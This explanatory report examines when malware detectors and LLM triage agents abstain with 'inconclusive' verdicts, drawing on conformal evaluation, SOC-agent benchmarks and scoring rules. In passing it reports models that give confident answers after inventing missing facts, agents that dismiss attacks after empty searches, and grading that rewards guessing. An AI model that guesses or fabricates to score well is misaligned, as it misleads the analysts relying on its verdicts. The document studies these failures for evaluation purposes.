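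The original method requires retraining the detector once for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their inductive version, which sets aside one part of the training data for calibration, took 11.5 hours. A cross-conformal version splits the data into ten parts and trains ten detectors, calibrating each on the part left out of its training. This version, which accepts a verdict if most of the ten detectors do, took about 36 hours.

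### Results on four years of new malware

Jordaney and colleagues tested Transcend on Android malware and on sorting Windows malware into families. They reported that it warned before a model began making consistently poor decisions. The Android test combined two separate collections of apps, which Barbero and colleagues argue made drift too easy to spot. On one measure of the difference between training and test malware, the combined data scored about 697, compared with an average of 190 for data that had changed naturally.

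Barbero and colleagues used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps, then tested on apps from the next 48 months without retraining. The detector, a linear model called Drebin, became worse than random within a year. The table gives F1 averaged over the test period, with and without abstention.

| Method | All verdicts | Accepted verdicts | Rejected verdicts |
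|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive, p-values | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Cross-conformal, p-values | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Inductive data split, plain probabilities | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Cross-conformal data split, plain probabilities | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Setting thresholds on plain probabilities hardly helped. With the inductive split, the rejected verdicts were better than the accepted ones. The p-values separated good verdicts from bad ones far more sharply.

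The F1 score of zero for rejected verdicts shows only that the detector would have caught none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues take it to mean that every rejected verdict would have been wrong, but F1 ignores benign apps that the detector correctly clears. The rejected group could still include many of these apps, and each would take up a reviewer's time.

Rejections started near the 15% limit and rose every year, averaging about 26 apps a day. The researchers compare that average with an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. They regard the rise as a useful warning that the detector needs retraining. When they instead minimised rejections while keeping F1 at 0.8 or higher on the calibration data, the rejection rate stayed below 10%, but more wrong verdicts got through as the malware changed.

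Transcendent's advantage over plain probabilities depended on drift. In a test on Windows programs from 2017, a wave of unfamiliar malware arrived in the sixth month. Transcendent rejected more verdicts and made no additional errors, while plain probabilities failed. On malicious PDFs collected over five weeks, with features designed to resist drift, plain probabilities worked much better, though they still rejected too few cases. A SOC whose data change slowly may therefore gain little from the more complicated method.

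### AURORA and detectors that retrain

Few organisations would leave a malware detector untouched for four years. Herzog and colleagues use an evaluation framework called AURORA to test detectors that retrain every month. One of them, Cavallaro, also co-wrote both Transcend papers, so the group is partly checking its own earlier work.

The main benchmark in the latest version holds 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine benign apps for each malicious one. The detectors first train on apps from 2021. Each month after that, they classify apps, receive correct labels for 400 apps chosen mainly for uncertainty, and retrain. Separately, the simulation withholds the least certain verdicts. It sets the threshold, without using labels, at the level that would have produced an average of 400 abstentions a month over the previous six months. The results cover the 30 months from July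 2022.

Herzog and colleagues compare ten detectors: Drebin, DeepDrebin (a neural network using the same features), Random Forest, SecSVM, HCC, CADE, DRMD, RAMDA, TIF and MalCertain. They add four Transcendent set-ups and try two confidence scores each for HCC and CADE, which makes 16 combinations. *DRMD* (2025) comes closest to the cost rules described earlier. Its detector learns by trial and error to choose between "malicious", "benign" and abstaining, which has a cost.

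AURORA measures reliability by whether wrong verdicts get low confidence. Its broadest measure averages selective risk over every level of coverage and subtracts the same average for a perfect ordering. Another gives the share of a month's errors that fall among the 400 least certain verdicts, and another gives the change in F1 once the system abstains. To measure stability, AURORA tracks how F1, the ordering of errors and the number of abstentions vary from month to month. The table shows six of the 16 combinations. Its "error ranking" is the chance that a wrong verdict has lower confidence than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

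| Detector and confidence score | F1, all verdicts | Errors among the 400 least certain | Change in F1 on accepted verdicts (points) | Error ranking, first to last six months | Share of apps withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 30.6% | +0.1 | 0.74 to 0.62 | 10.3% |
| DeepDrebin, ordinary confidence | 38.5% | 30.3% | −7.4 | 0.72 to 0.65 | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin, cross-conformal | 38.4% | 26.7% | +7.0 | 0.71 to 0.61 | 11.4% |
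| HCC, ordinary confidence | 39.1% | 27.4% | −13.3 | 0.64 to 0.65 | 10.2% |
| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 39.1% | 17.2% | +4.1 | 0.62 to 0.48 | 16.2% |
| CADE, distance from class centres | 38.3% | 18.0% | +4.2 | 0.56 to 0.51 | 12.7% |

Choosing 400 apps at random would catch 11.7% of a month's errors. Every score caught more than that, but none caught a third. DRMD was the best detector, but DeepDrebin ordered its errors best across all levels of coverage. A buyer who compares products on F1 alone could therefore choose one that abstains on the wrong cases.

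Some scores were least reliable for the verdicts they ranked as most confident. The typical error rate over all verdicts was 8.1%, but it was 13.0% among the 1% that DRMD ranked as most confident and 16.8% among CADE's top 1%. CADE measures novelty by how far each app lies from the centres of the known classes, on the assumption that errors lie far out. On this benchmark, the errors clustered near the centres.

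Abstaining lowered F1 on the accepted verdicts in nine of the 16 combinations. This happens when a score marks many correct "malicious" verdicts as doubtful, because withholding them removes detections faster than it removes errors. The loss matters less if a competent analyst then examines the withheld apps and finds the malware, and Herzog and colleagues note that their figure excludes the result of that review. Conversely, the comparison with similar training apps raised HCC's F1 but caught far fewer of its errors, so a SOC should look at both F1 and the number of errors caught.

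All four Transcendent set-ups raised F1 on accepted verdicts by 6 to 7 points. That is far less than the rise from 0.483 to 0.950 in the earlier experiment, but the comparison isn't fair because the data differ and the AURORA detectors retrain. Herzog and colleagues also used Transcendent's p-values only to rank cases, and replaced its labelled search for thresholds with their own label-free method.

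All 16 combinations lost between 0.81 and 1.61 points of F1 a month, and in 13 the error ranking also got worse. Conformal evaluation did not prevent this, and the ranking deteriorated faster with Transcendent than with the same detectors' ordinary confidence. The number of abstentions also varied, even though the simulation reset the threshold every month. In a run with 50 new labels a month and a target of 400 abstentions, CADE with ordinary confidence abstained on between 33 and 2,216 apps a month.

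On two older Android datasets, F1 mostly held steady or rose instead of falling, but confidence scores can get worse even when F1 does not. With 50 labels a month on one of these datasets, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while its error ranking fell from 0.76 to 0.46. By the end, its wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

The benchmark probably contains too few ambiguous cases. It labels an app malicious if at least two antivirus engines flag it and leaves out apps that exactly one engine flags, which are among the most likely candidates for an inconclusive verdict. The study also covers only Android apps with one kind of feature, and it assumes that analysts label apps correctly and immediately.

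*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a method by Kalný and colleagues meant to make drift understandable to people. The method trains decision trees on successive periods and compares the rules they produce for six malware families, with Transcendent as one of its baselines. A SOC can use changes in these rules to see that a family has changed and how, which is more useful for deciding when to retrain than for deciding whether to abstain on a single file.

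### What the guarantee covers

Conformal evaluation takes its p-values from conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of labels instead of a single verdict. The set is guaranteed to contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. A set containing both "malicious" and "benign" indicates an ambiguous case, and an empty set indicates one that resembles neither class.

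Conformal prediction as used here assumes a closed world, in which every new case belongs to a known class. Its guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that old and new cases could swap places in the sequence without changing the statistics. Malware authors break exchangeability whenever they change their methods to avoid detection. Barbero and colleagues tested CP-Reject, an earlier method that uses conformal prediction to decide when to abstain. On the drifting Android data, the verdicts it accepted were hardly better than those it rejected. CP-Reject did much better on the PDFs.

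Conformal evaluation drops the guarantee about correct labels and treats a low p-value as a sign that the assumptions have failed. It guarantees only that, as long as new malware resembles the calibration examples, a threshold of 0.15 will reject at most about 15% of the malicious apps that the detector correctly identifies. This limits needless reviews of familiar cases, but not the number of wrong verdicts that the evaluator accepts.

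An attacker can exploit this gap, because a p-value falls only when the features that the evaluator compares look unusual. AURORA measures natural drift, including the evolution of malware, but does not test an attacker who studies a particular detector and adjusts an app until it passes. The same problem arises if a thief signs in on the payroll clerk's own laptop, at her usual hour and from her usual address. A detector that uses only those details will classify the login as benign, and the evaluator will rate it as typical of her.

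## Do language models say "inconclusive" when the evidence runs out?

A malware detector judges a case on a fixed set of features. An investigating agent is a language model that can run searches, read the results and choose what to look up next. If a thief signs in on a payroll clerk's laptop at her usual hour, an agent can then search her mailbox and find a new rule forwarding invoices to an outside address.

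After each search, the agent can give a verdict, search again or abstain. Unlike a classifier, it can therefore fail by stopping its searches too early or by misreading a search that found nothing.

### One attack and one quiet half-hour

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested an agent that could answer "uncertain". They used two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one with no attack and one in which an attacker probed the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. They made up the alert, which said only "Suspicious behaviour", so the agent had to rely on the logs.

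The agent calls the same language model three times, with different instructions. In the first call, the model receives the alert and a summary of the network log, which lists event counts, the most frequent warnings and the busiest addresses. It selects up to four prepared database queries, can add one of its own, and chooses keywords to look for in the text logs. Ordinary software then runs the queries and keyword searches. In the second call, the model summarises the results. In the third, it returns "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or requests one more round. The instructions for the third call tell it to answer "malicious" or "benign" only when confidence is high.

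For comparison, the researchers also gave the third call only the alert and the summary, with no searches. They ran each of four models 100 times on each set of logs. Each table cell gives the number of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order.

| Model | Attack logs, summary only | Attack logs, with searches | Quiet logs, summary only | Quiet logs, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
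| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

Given only the summary, no model ever called the attack malicious. The paper's text says all four called it benign, but according to its own counts, three of them mostly answered "uncertain". That answer was reasonable because the summary didn't settle the matter, but the paper scores it as an error. Gemma, the fourth model, answered "benign" every time, often without giving a reason.

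Searching made a large difference on the attack logs, where every model then found the attack in at least 81 of 100 runs. On the quiet logs, three models abstained in 10% to 48% of runs. GPT-5-mini abstained in every run, even though it had requested a second round of searches in 98 of them.

GPT-5-mini made no wrong verdicts, but an agent that never closes a benign alert saves a SOC very little work, because nearly all alerts are benign. A benign verdict is also harder to justify than a malicious one, because the agent has to judge that it has looked everywhere an attack would show. One striking trace, such as the 286 failed logins for a single user in these logs, can be enough for a malicious verdict.

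Eilertsen and colleagues argue that fewer wrong verdicts are worth some extra uncertainty, which is reasonable as long as reviewers can keep up. But their evidence is thin because the experiment covers only two cases. Running a model a hundred times on the same logs measures how consistent it is on one case. The models were also small or old, even by the standards of early 2026.

An "uncertain" verdict prevents a missed attack only if somebody then looks at the case. *CORTEX*, a triage system developed partly by the vendor Fluency Security (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), labels an alert "Undetermined" when there is insufficient evidence. It classes these alerts as non-actionable, along with false positives, and doesn't escalate them. A SOC that used this label without changing the routing would close alerts on which the system had abstained.

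### Searches that find nothing

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded logs through a working log-search system. Each agent starts with one alert and has to choose its own searches. The main sample has 1,247 alerts from four days, 225 of them related to an attack. The agents can only escalate or dismiss an alert, so the benchmark measures what they do with thin evidence when they can't abstain.

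The researchers compared five ways of organising an investigation, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct makes up to five, choosing each one after reading the previous result.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes and answers checking questions before it revises.

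The simplest method did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification dismissed 70.2% and used more than six times as much text per alert.

Empty searches led to many of the wrongly dismissed attacks. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. On benign alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

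An empty search is evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found something in a real attack. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the clerk's login is a thief's, and the agent searches for new forwarding rules. Suppose also that thieves create such a rule 80% of the time and clerks almost never do. If the mail log is complete, an empty result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. But if the mail log never arrived, or the agent misspelt the clerk's username, the search would come back empty whether or not the login was a thief's, so the chance is still 1%. With the costs and the fallible reviewer assumed earlier, the system should close the case at 0.2% and send it to a reviewer at 1%.

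Across the five methods in ALERT-BENCH, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal. Of these, 211 (18.4%) involved attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed after empty searches was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

This suggests a simple rule for abstaining: if no search returned a record, the agent may not dismiss the alert. On these counts, the rule would have changed those 1,148 dismissals to inconclusive verdicts, including 211 of the 602 missed attacks. It would have required about five reviews for each of those attacks, and would require far more in a SOC where attacks are much rarer.

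More searching didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. In the 120 cases where ReAct and Direct-Prompt both found records on the same attack, they performed similarly, with ReAct escalating 79 and Direct-Prompt 85. But ReAct found no records more often. It also averaged fewer productive searches before a dismissal (0.92) than before an escalation (1.24), even though nobody else will check a dismissal.

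These figures are correlations, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise for other reasons. But a later system using the same search tools found records for every attack alert in the sample, so the five methods missed evidence they could have found.

Reviewing their own decisions made the agents less accurate. With Self-Refine, they changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. With Chain-of-Verification, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. The two methods erred in opposite directions, with false alarms rising from 8 to 65 under Self-Refine and detected attacks falling from 121 to 67 under Chain-of-Verification. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine reversals, the agents had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the evidence they already had.

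### AIDA and its missing third verdict

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the investigation among several roles. A Strategist chooses up to five searches per round. Ordinary software runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The Strategist then commits to a classification and cites its evidence. An Adversary, which sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge then decides the case or orders another round and specifies what to look for.

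The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either a positive reason to think the activity is benign or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. An empty search alone isn't enough to dismiss an alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts to analysts, and all but 12 were real attacks. That was 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five simpler methods.

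AIDA has no inconclusive verdict. An investigation can last at most three rounds, and in the last one the Judge has to escalate or dismiss, however thin the evidence. Its instructions describe a confidence below 0.5 as a sign that it "would prefer additional evidence but must commit". A case may meet neither the standard for escalation nor the one for dismissal, and the prompt sets no default for such cases. It does describe a missed attack as much worse than a needless escalation, which favours escalating.

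In the main test, which used GPT-4.1, every investigation ended in the first round, so neither the extra rounds nor the forced decision affected the results. Other models used more rounds on a smaller set of alerts. In those rounds, GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong classifications and made no correct ones wrong, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 but made 33 correct ones wrong.

AIDA's reviewing roles also seem to have added less than its headline result suggests. The Judge correctly overruled the Strategist 31 times in the main test, but all 31 cases were false alarms, so the review caught none of the attacks that the Strategist had dismissed. On a subset of 300 alerts with 54 attacks, the Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full system, and used less than a fifth as much text. The full system reduced false alarms from five to one, but the difference in overall score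 was within the margin of error.

The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of the improvement. They describe dismissing an alert as the higher-stakes decision, tell the model to try different searches after an empty result, and warn that a lack of supporting events doesn't make an alert benign. The paper includes these instructions but not those for the five simpler methods, so it is hard to separate the effect of better wording from that of dividing the work.

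Some of the remaining errors look like good candidates for an inconclusive verdict. For three of the seven missed attacks, the log line was identical to one from benign activity except for the time and a process number. If the surrounding logs don't distinguish the two, neither verdict is justified. In a second scenario, AIDA missed one attack out of 20. The Strategist had searched for a web address path that appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. All three roles then agreed to dismiss the alert.

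### Abstention outside security

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) helps to show whether models are reluctant to abstain only on alerts or on general questions too. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. Some rested on a false premise, and others were about things nobody knows. Maths and science problems from which the researchers had removed the facts needed to solve them were the closest to a login with missing logs.

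Abstention ranged from almost perfect on well-known mysteries to almost none on one set of medical questions. Larger versions of the Llama model abstained no better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse than the models they were built on, with abstention falling by 24% on average. Their written reasoning often contained doubts, but they still gave definite final answers, sometimes after making up the missing facts. Letting one of these models reason at greater length improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

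Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers too strongly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail to abstain even when their internal states indicate that a problem can't be solved. A prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often without adding many needless abstentions. A SOC could similarly tell its agent which missing records should prevent a benign verdict.

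The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, the newest from early 2025, so it doesn't establish a general rule about reasoning models. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but it abstained too much in the web-server test.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. Both included an option to abstain. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the published accuracy figures.

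| Model | Abstained, right answer available | Abstained, right answer removed | Share of answers that were right, right answer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | About 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | About 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | About 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | About 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | About 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | About 60% |
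| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | About 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | About 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues count any abstention as false when the right answer is available. That is harsh, because the models couldn't consult the research and may not have known the answer. Astra's abstentions look partly justified, since it was right far more often than the others when it answered. But it answered only about 34% of all the questions correctly, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained.

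When the correct answer was removed from the options, Astra's rate of answering fell only from 37% to 26%. It still chose an option about 70% as often as before, although every option was now wrong. Only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 abstained more often by a statistically significant margin. Language models generated the questions and no expert checked them, and choosing from a list differs from investigating an alert.

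Current models are better at recognising gaps in their factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gave wrong answers more readily on a different set of hard factual questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's own report on the model, it was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%. That leaves 27% wrong, about two wrong answers for every "unsure".

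These results show that a model can learn not to answer when it lacks the relevant fact. Triage is a different problem because the agent must detect that a log is missing or that its search was too narrow. Neither security test included any of these frontier models, so it is still unknown how the models would handle an alert with insufficient evidence.

### Confidence, agreement and trained abstention

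A SOC that wants its agent to abstain has to choose a signal to trigger abstention. The easiest to obtain is stated confidence, a number the model outputs with its verdict. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which these numbers were unreliable or didn't carry over to new tasks, and others in which training or careful prompting improved them.

One alert in AIDA's records shows that high stated confidence can be wrong. The Strategist was 95% confident that seven successful logins to one employee's mailbox in three minutes were an attack. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and that all seven came from one internal address, which fits a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

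The Adversary's own scores were more useful, but still limited. The Adversary rated its challenge at 0.8 or higher in all 31 cases that the Judge overturned, and at 0.2 or lower in all the others, which included all 19 of AIDA's final errors. A SOC that sent only strongly challenged cases to a person would therefore have caught none of those errors.

A system can also use agreement between samples as a signal, by running the same investigation several times and abstaining if the answers differ. This detects unstable answers, but runs that lack the same evidence can all make the same mistake. When Gemma was given only the summary, it labeled the attack logs benign in all 100 runs. Self-Consistency took a majority vote over three investigations and still dismissed 54.2% of attacks. A majority vote also discards the disagreement that could have triggered an abstention.

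Disagreement between methods may be more informative. The five simpler methods in ALERT-BENCH all escalated the same 32 alerts, all of them attacks. All five dismissed another 905, of which 26 were attacks, and they disagreed on the remaining 310. A system that abstained on those 310 would have missed 11.6% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best single method. But it would have sent 27.4% of alerts to analysts, and just three of the five methods together use about twice as much text as AIDA, which missed far fewer attacks. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test such a system, so its results here are only calculated from their counts.

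Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learns to output the exact words "I don't know", which software can detect without interpreting a vague reply. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to teach it to abstain and then explain why it can't answer. The improvement carried over to two benchmarks the model hadn't trained on. *Abstain-R1* also found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that reasoning and abstention need not conflict if the rewards are right.

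None of this training used security alerts, and SOC records seldom show whether the available logs justified a verdict. Researchers could get round this by taking a solved case and removing the record that settled it, much as AbstentionBench removes facts from maths problems. Each altered case would need to stay paired with the original, as in the Arctic test, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by calling every alert inconclusive.

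## How should inconclusive verdicts be scored, and how can they be abused?

Suppose a SOC tries two triage tools on the same 1,000 alerts. Tool A decides all 1,000 and makes 50 errors, so it is 95% accurate. Tool B decides 600, makes 6 errors and leaves the other 400 to analysts. B is 99% accurate on the alerts it decides, but it probably left the hardest ones to the analysts. If they misjudge more than 44 of those 400 (11%), the SOC ends up with more errors than A would have made alone.

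A program that answers "benign" every time is also 99% accurate here, though it misses all ten attacks.

Total cost, including the cost of review, is a better guide. The table uses the costs from the Lisbon login, which are 1,000 for a missed attack, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. It assumes that A misses 5 attacks and raises 45 false alarms, that B misses 1 attack and raises 5 false alarms, and that 8 of the 10 attacks are among the 400 alerts B sends for review.

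| Arrangement | Accuracy over all 1,000 alerts | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A alone | 95.0% | 5 | 45 | 5,450 |
| Tool B, perfect reviewers | 99.4% | 1 | 5 | 1,450 |
| Tool B, reviewers who miss 17% of attacks and flag 35% of benign alerts | 85.5% | 2.4 | 142 | 4,180 |
| Tool B, reviewers who miss 40% and flag 35% | 85.4% | 4.2 | 142 | 6,020 |
| Tool B, 400 alerts closed unread | 98.6% | 9 | 5 | 9,050 |
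| Always "benign" | 99.0% | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |

Apart from the row with perfect reviewers, ranking these options by accuracy nearly reverses their correct order. Reviewers who raise many false alarms that do little harm lower accuracy, while closing 400 alerts unread raises it but lets eight more attacks through. B is better than A with the first set of fallible reviewers and worse with the second, although the software is the same in both rows.

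### Measures for systems that abstain

Few SOCs know their costs or their reviewers' error rates, so researchers usually compare abstaining systems with measures that don't depend on either. The simplest is selective risk at a fixed coverage. To compare A with B, the SOC ranks A's verdicts by confidence and keeps the top 600. If 4 of A's 50 errors are among them, A's selective risk at 60% coverage is 0.7%, against 1.0% for B, so A would be the better tool despite its lower headline accuracy.

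Scoring at a single coverage level suits a buyer who knows how many alerts the staff can review. Researchers developing new methods want one number for all levels, and most use the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk as coverage rises from near zero to 100%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. If a system's most confident verdict is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, and the error stays in the calculation at every higher coverage level. With 1,000 verdicts, an error in the most confident one adds nearly eleven times as much to the area as an error in the 500th most confident.

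Their replacement, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), divides accepted errors by all cases, including those where the system abstained. For tool B that is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%. An error ranked first now counts only about twice as much as one ranked 500th. The area is also easy to interpret because it is the share of all cases that end in an undetected error, averaged over every threshold. For a tool as accurate as tool A, it would be 2.5% if the confidence scores were random and about 0.1% if every error ranked below every correct verdict.

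The choice of measure changes which method ranks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three changed with the measure on five of them. On one dataset, AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and also worse at ranking its errors. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446, had worsened the better method's score, and they came from images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. SOC records also contain many doubtful labels. The broadest measure in AURORA, the malware framework described earlier, is a variant of AURC with the same weakness.

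Still, a SOC has some reason to weight confident errors heavily, because it closes confident "benign" verdicts without review. It would do better to examine the coverage levels it might use, and Traub and colleagues suggest limiting the area to a relevant range. In their basic form, both areas treat a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. AUGRC accepts other error weights, but someone has to choose them.

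### Is "inconclusive" an error?

Forensic scientists have long disagreed about how to score inconclusive verdicts. A firearms examiner who compares marks on two bullets can conclude that the same gun fired both, that different guns did, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Suppose an examiner makes 100 test comparisons, gets 60 right and 1 wrong, and calls 39 inconclusive. The error rate is 1% if the inconclusives count as correct, 1.6% if the scorer leaves them out, and 40% if they count as errors.

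Critics of the low figures argue that every test pair has a true answer, and that examiners can hide their mistakes by avoiding the hard comparisons. Defenders reply that some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to tell, so "inconclusive" is the correct answer. Each argument is sound for different bullets, so a fair score depends on whether the evidence in each test case was sufficient, as well as on which gun fired the bullet. The paired cases suggested earlier would supply this information for alerts, since "inconclusive" is right when the deciding log is missing and wrong when it is present.

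### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models count an abstention as a failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

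Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could score an abstention lower than a fair answer containing false statements. They conclude that adding a few specialised tests for made-up answers won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Letting a model search for information doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search fails, as when a triage agent's log searches find nothing.

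They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

With t at 0.9, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering. At 90% the expected score is zero, and at 80% it is −1, so the model should abstain. This is Chow's rule again, with an abstention a tenth as bad as an error. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

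Some school and university entrance exams already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that mainstream benchmarks should do the same and state the threshold. One model can then adjust its answers to do well at every threshold, and an evaluator can check whether it abstains more as the threshold rises. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often may score best under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains may score best under another.

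In the earlier web-server experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues, with searches allowed, Gemma 3 27B was right in 133 of 200 runs. GPT-5-mini was right in 100 because it abstained on all the quiet logs. Right-or-wrong grading therefore puts Gemma well ahead. With t at 0.9, Gemma loses 36 points for its four wrong verdicts and drops to 97, just behind GPT-5-mini's 100. Claude 3 Haiku scores higher than both under either system. None of the models was told about a penalty, so the calculation shows only that the grading affects the ranking.

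A single threshold does not work for rare attacks. With t at 0.9, tool A from the start of this section scores 500, tool B scores 540, and the program that always answers "benign" scores 900. The two kinds of error need separate penalties. Given the costs in the Lisbon example, a tool should be 99.9% confident before answering "benign" and 90% confident before answering "malicious", so the penalty should be 999 points for a missed attack and 9 for a false alarm. The scores are then −4,450 for A, −450 for B and −9,000 for "always benign". This ranks them in the same order as their total costs with perfect reviewers. Like those totals, the scores ignore what people do with the 400 alerts.

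### Objections and later tests

Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best strategy, but they don't show experimentally how much of today's guessing it causes. Models from one developer can differ greatly in how often they guess, as OpenAI's Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did on the Arctic questions, so popular benchmarks don't force every model to guess.

The training results described earlier, such as those of *Abstain-R1*, support the argument better because they show that rewarding abstention can teach a model to abstain. Stating in the prompt how serious an error would be is less effective, since on its own it barely helped in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test.

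The remedy also depends on the model being able to estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that answers everything and is right 89% of the time scores −0.1 per question at t = 0.9, which is worse than a program that always prints "I don't know". That ranking is correct if errors do that much harm, but a leaderboard built on it would place many useful models below one that never answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, since the ideal penalty would reflect the harm in each application. They also acknowledge that scoring responses only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out degrees of error and other ways of expressing doubt, such as asking a question. Asking is often the best response for an agent that can request another log.

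### A trial with an unclear denominator

In 2026, the security vendor Stellar Cyber published results from 124 days of customer trials of its automatic triage software, covering 138,475 alerts. According to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour*, the software closed 8,047 alerts as confident false positives, which was 64% of all its verdicts, and escalated another 1,875 as real threats. That implies about 12,600 verdicts, covering only 9% of the alerts.

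Stellar Cyber's own press release, however, applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts. That would mean about 88,600 closures, eleven times as many. The release also puts escalations at 15% of all alerts, or about 20,800. One of its headings gives yet another version, "64% of False Positives closed; 15% of True Positives escalated". Taken literally, the second half would mean that the software failed to escalate 85% of real threats, which the company surely didn't intend.

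The counts fit the smaller denominator, because 1,875 is also 15% of 12,600. On that reading, the software closed 5.8% of the alerts in the trial. According to the product's documentation, Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, the software by default automatically analyses only cases with a critical severity score, up to 560 a day. This may explain the gap, but it is unclear whether the trials used those settings.

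The published results also have no category for inconclusive verdicts, grouping alerts only as closed, escalated or "informational". Yet the documentation lists "inconclusive" as one of four possible verdicts and advises customers to review those alerts. Using the smaller denominator, about 2,650 alerts were informational, and the software logged them but took no further action. If some of those were inconclusive, people may never have looked at them.

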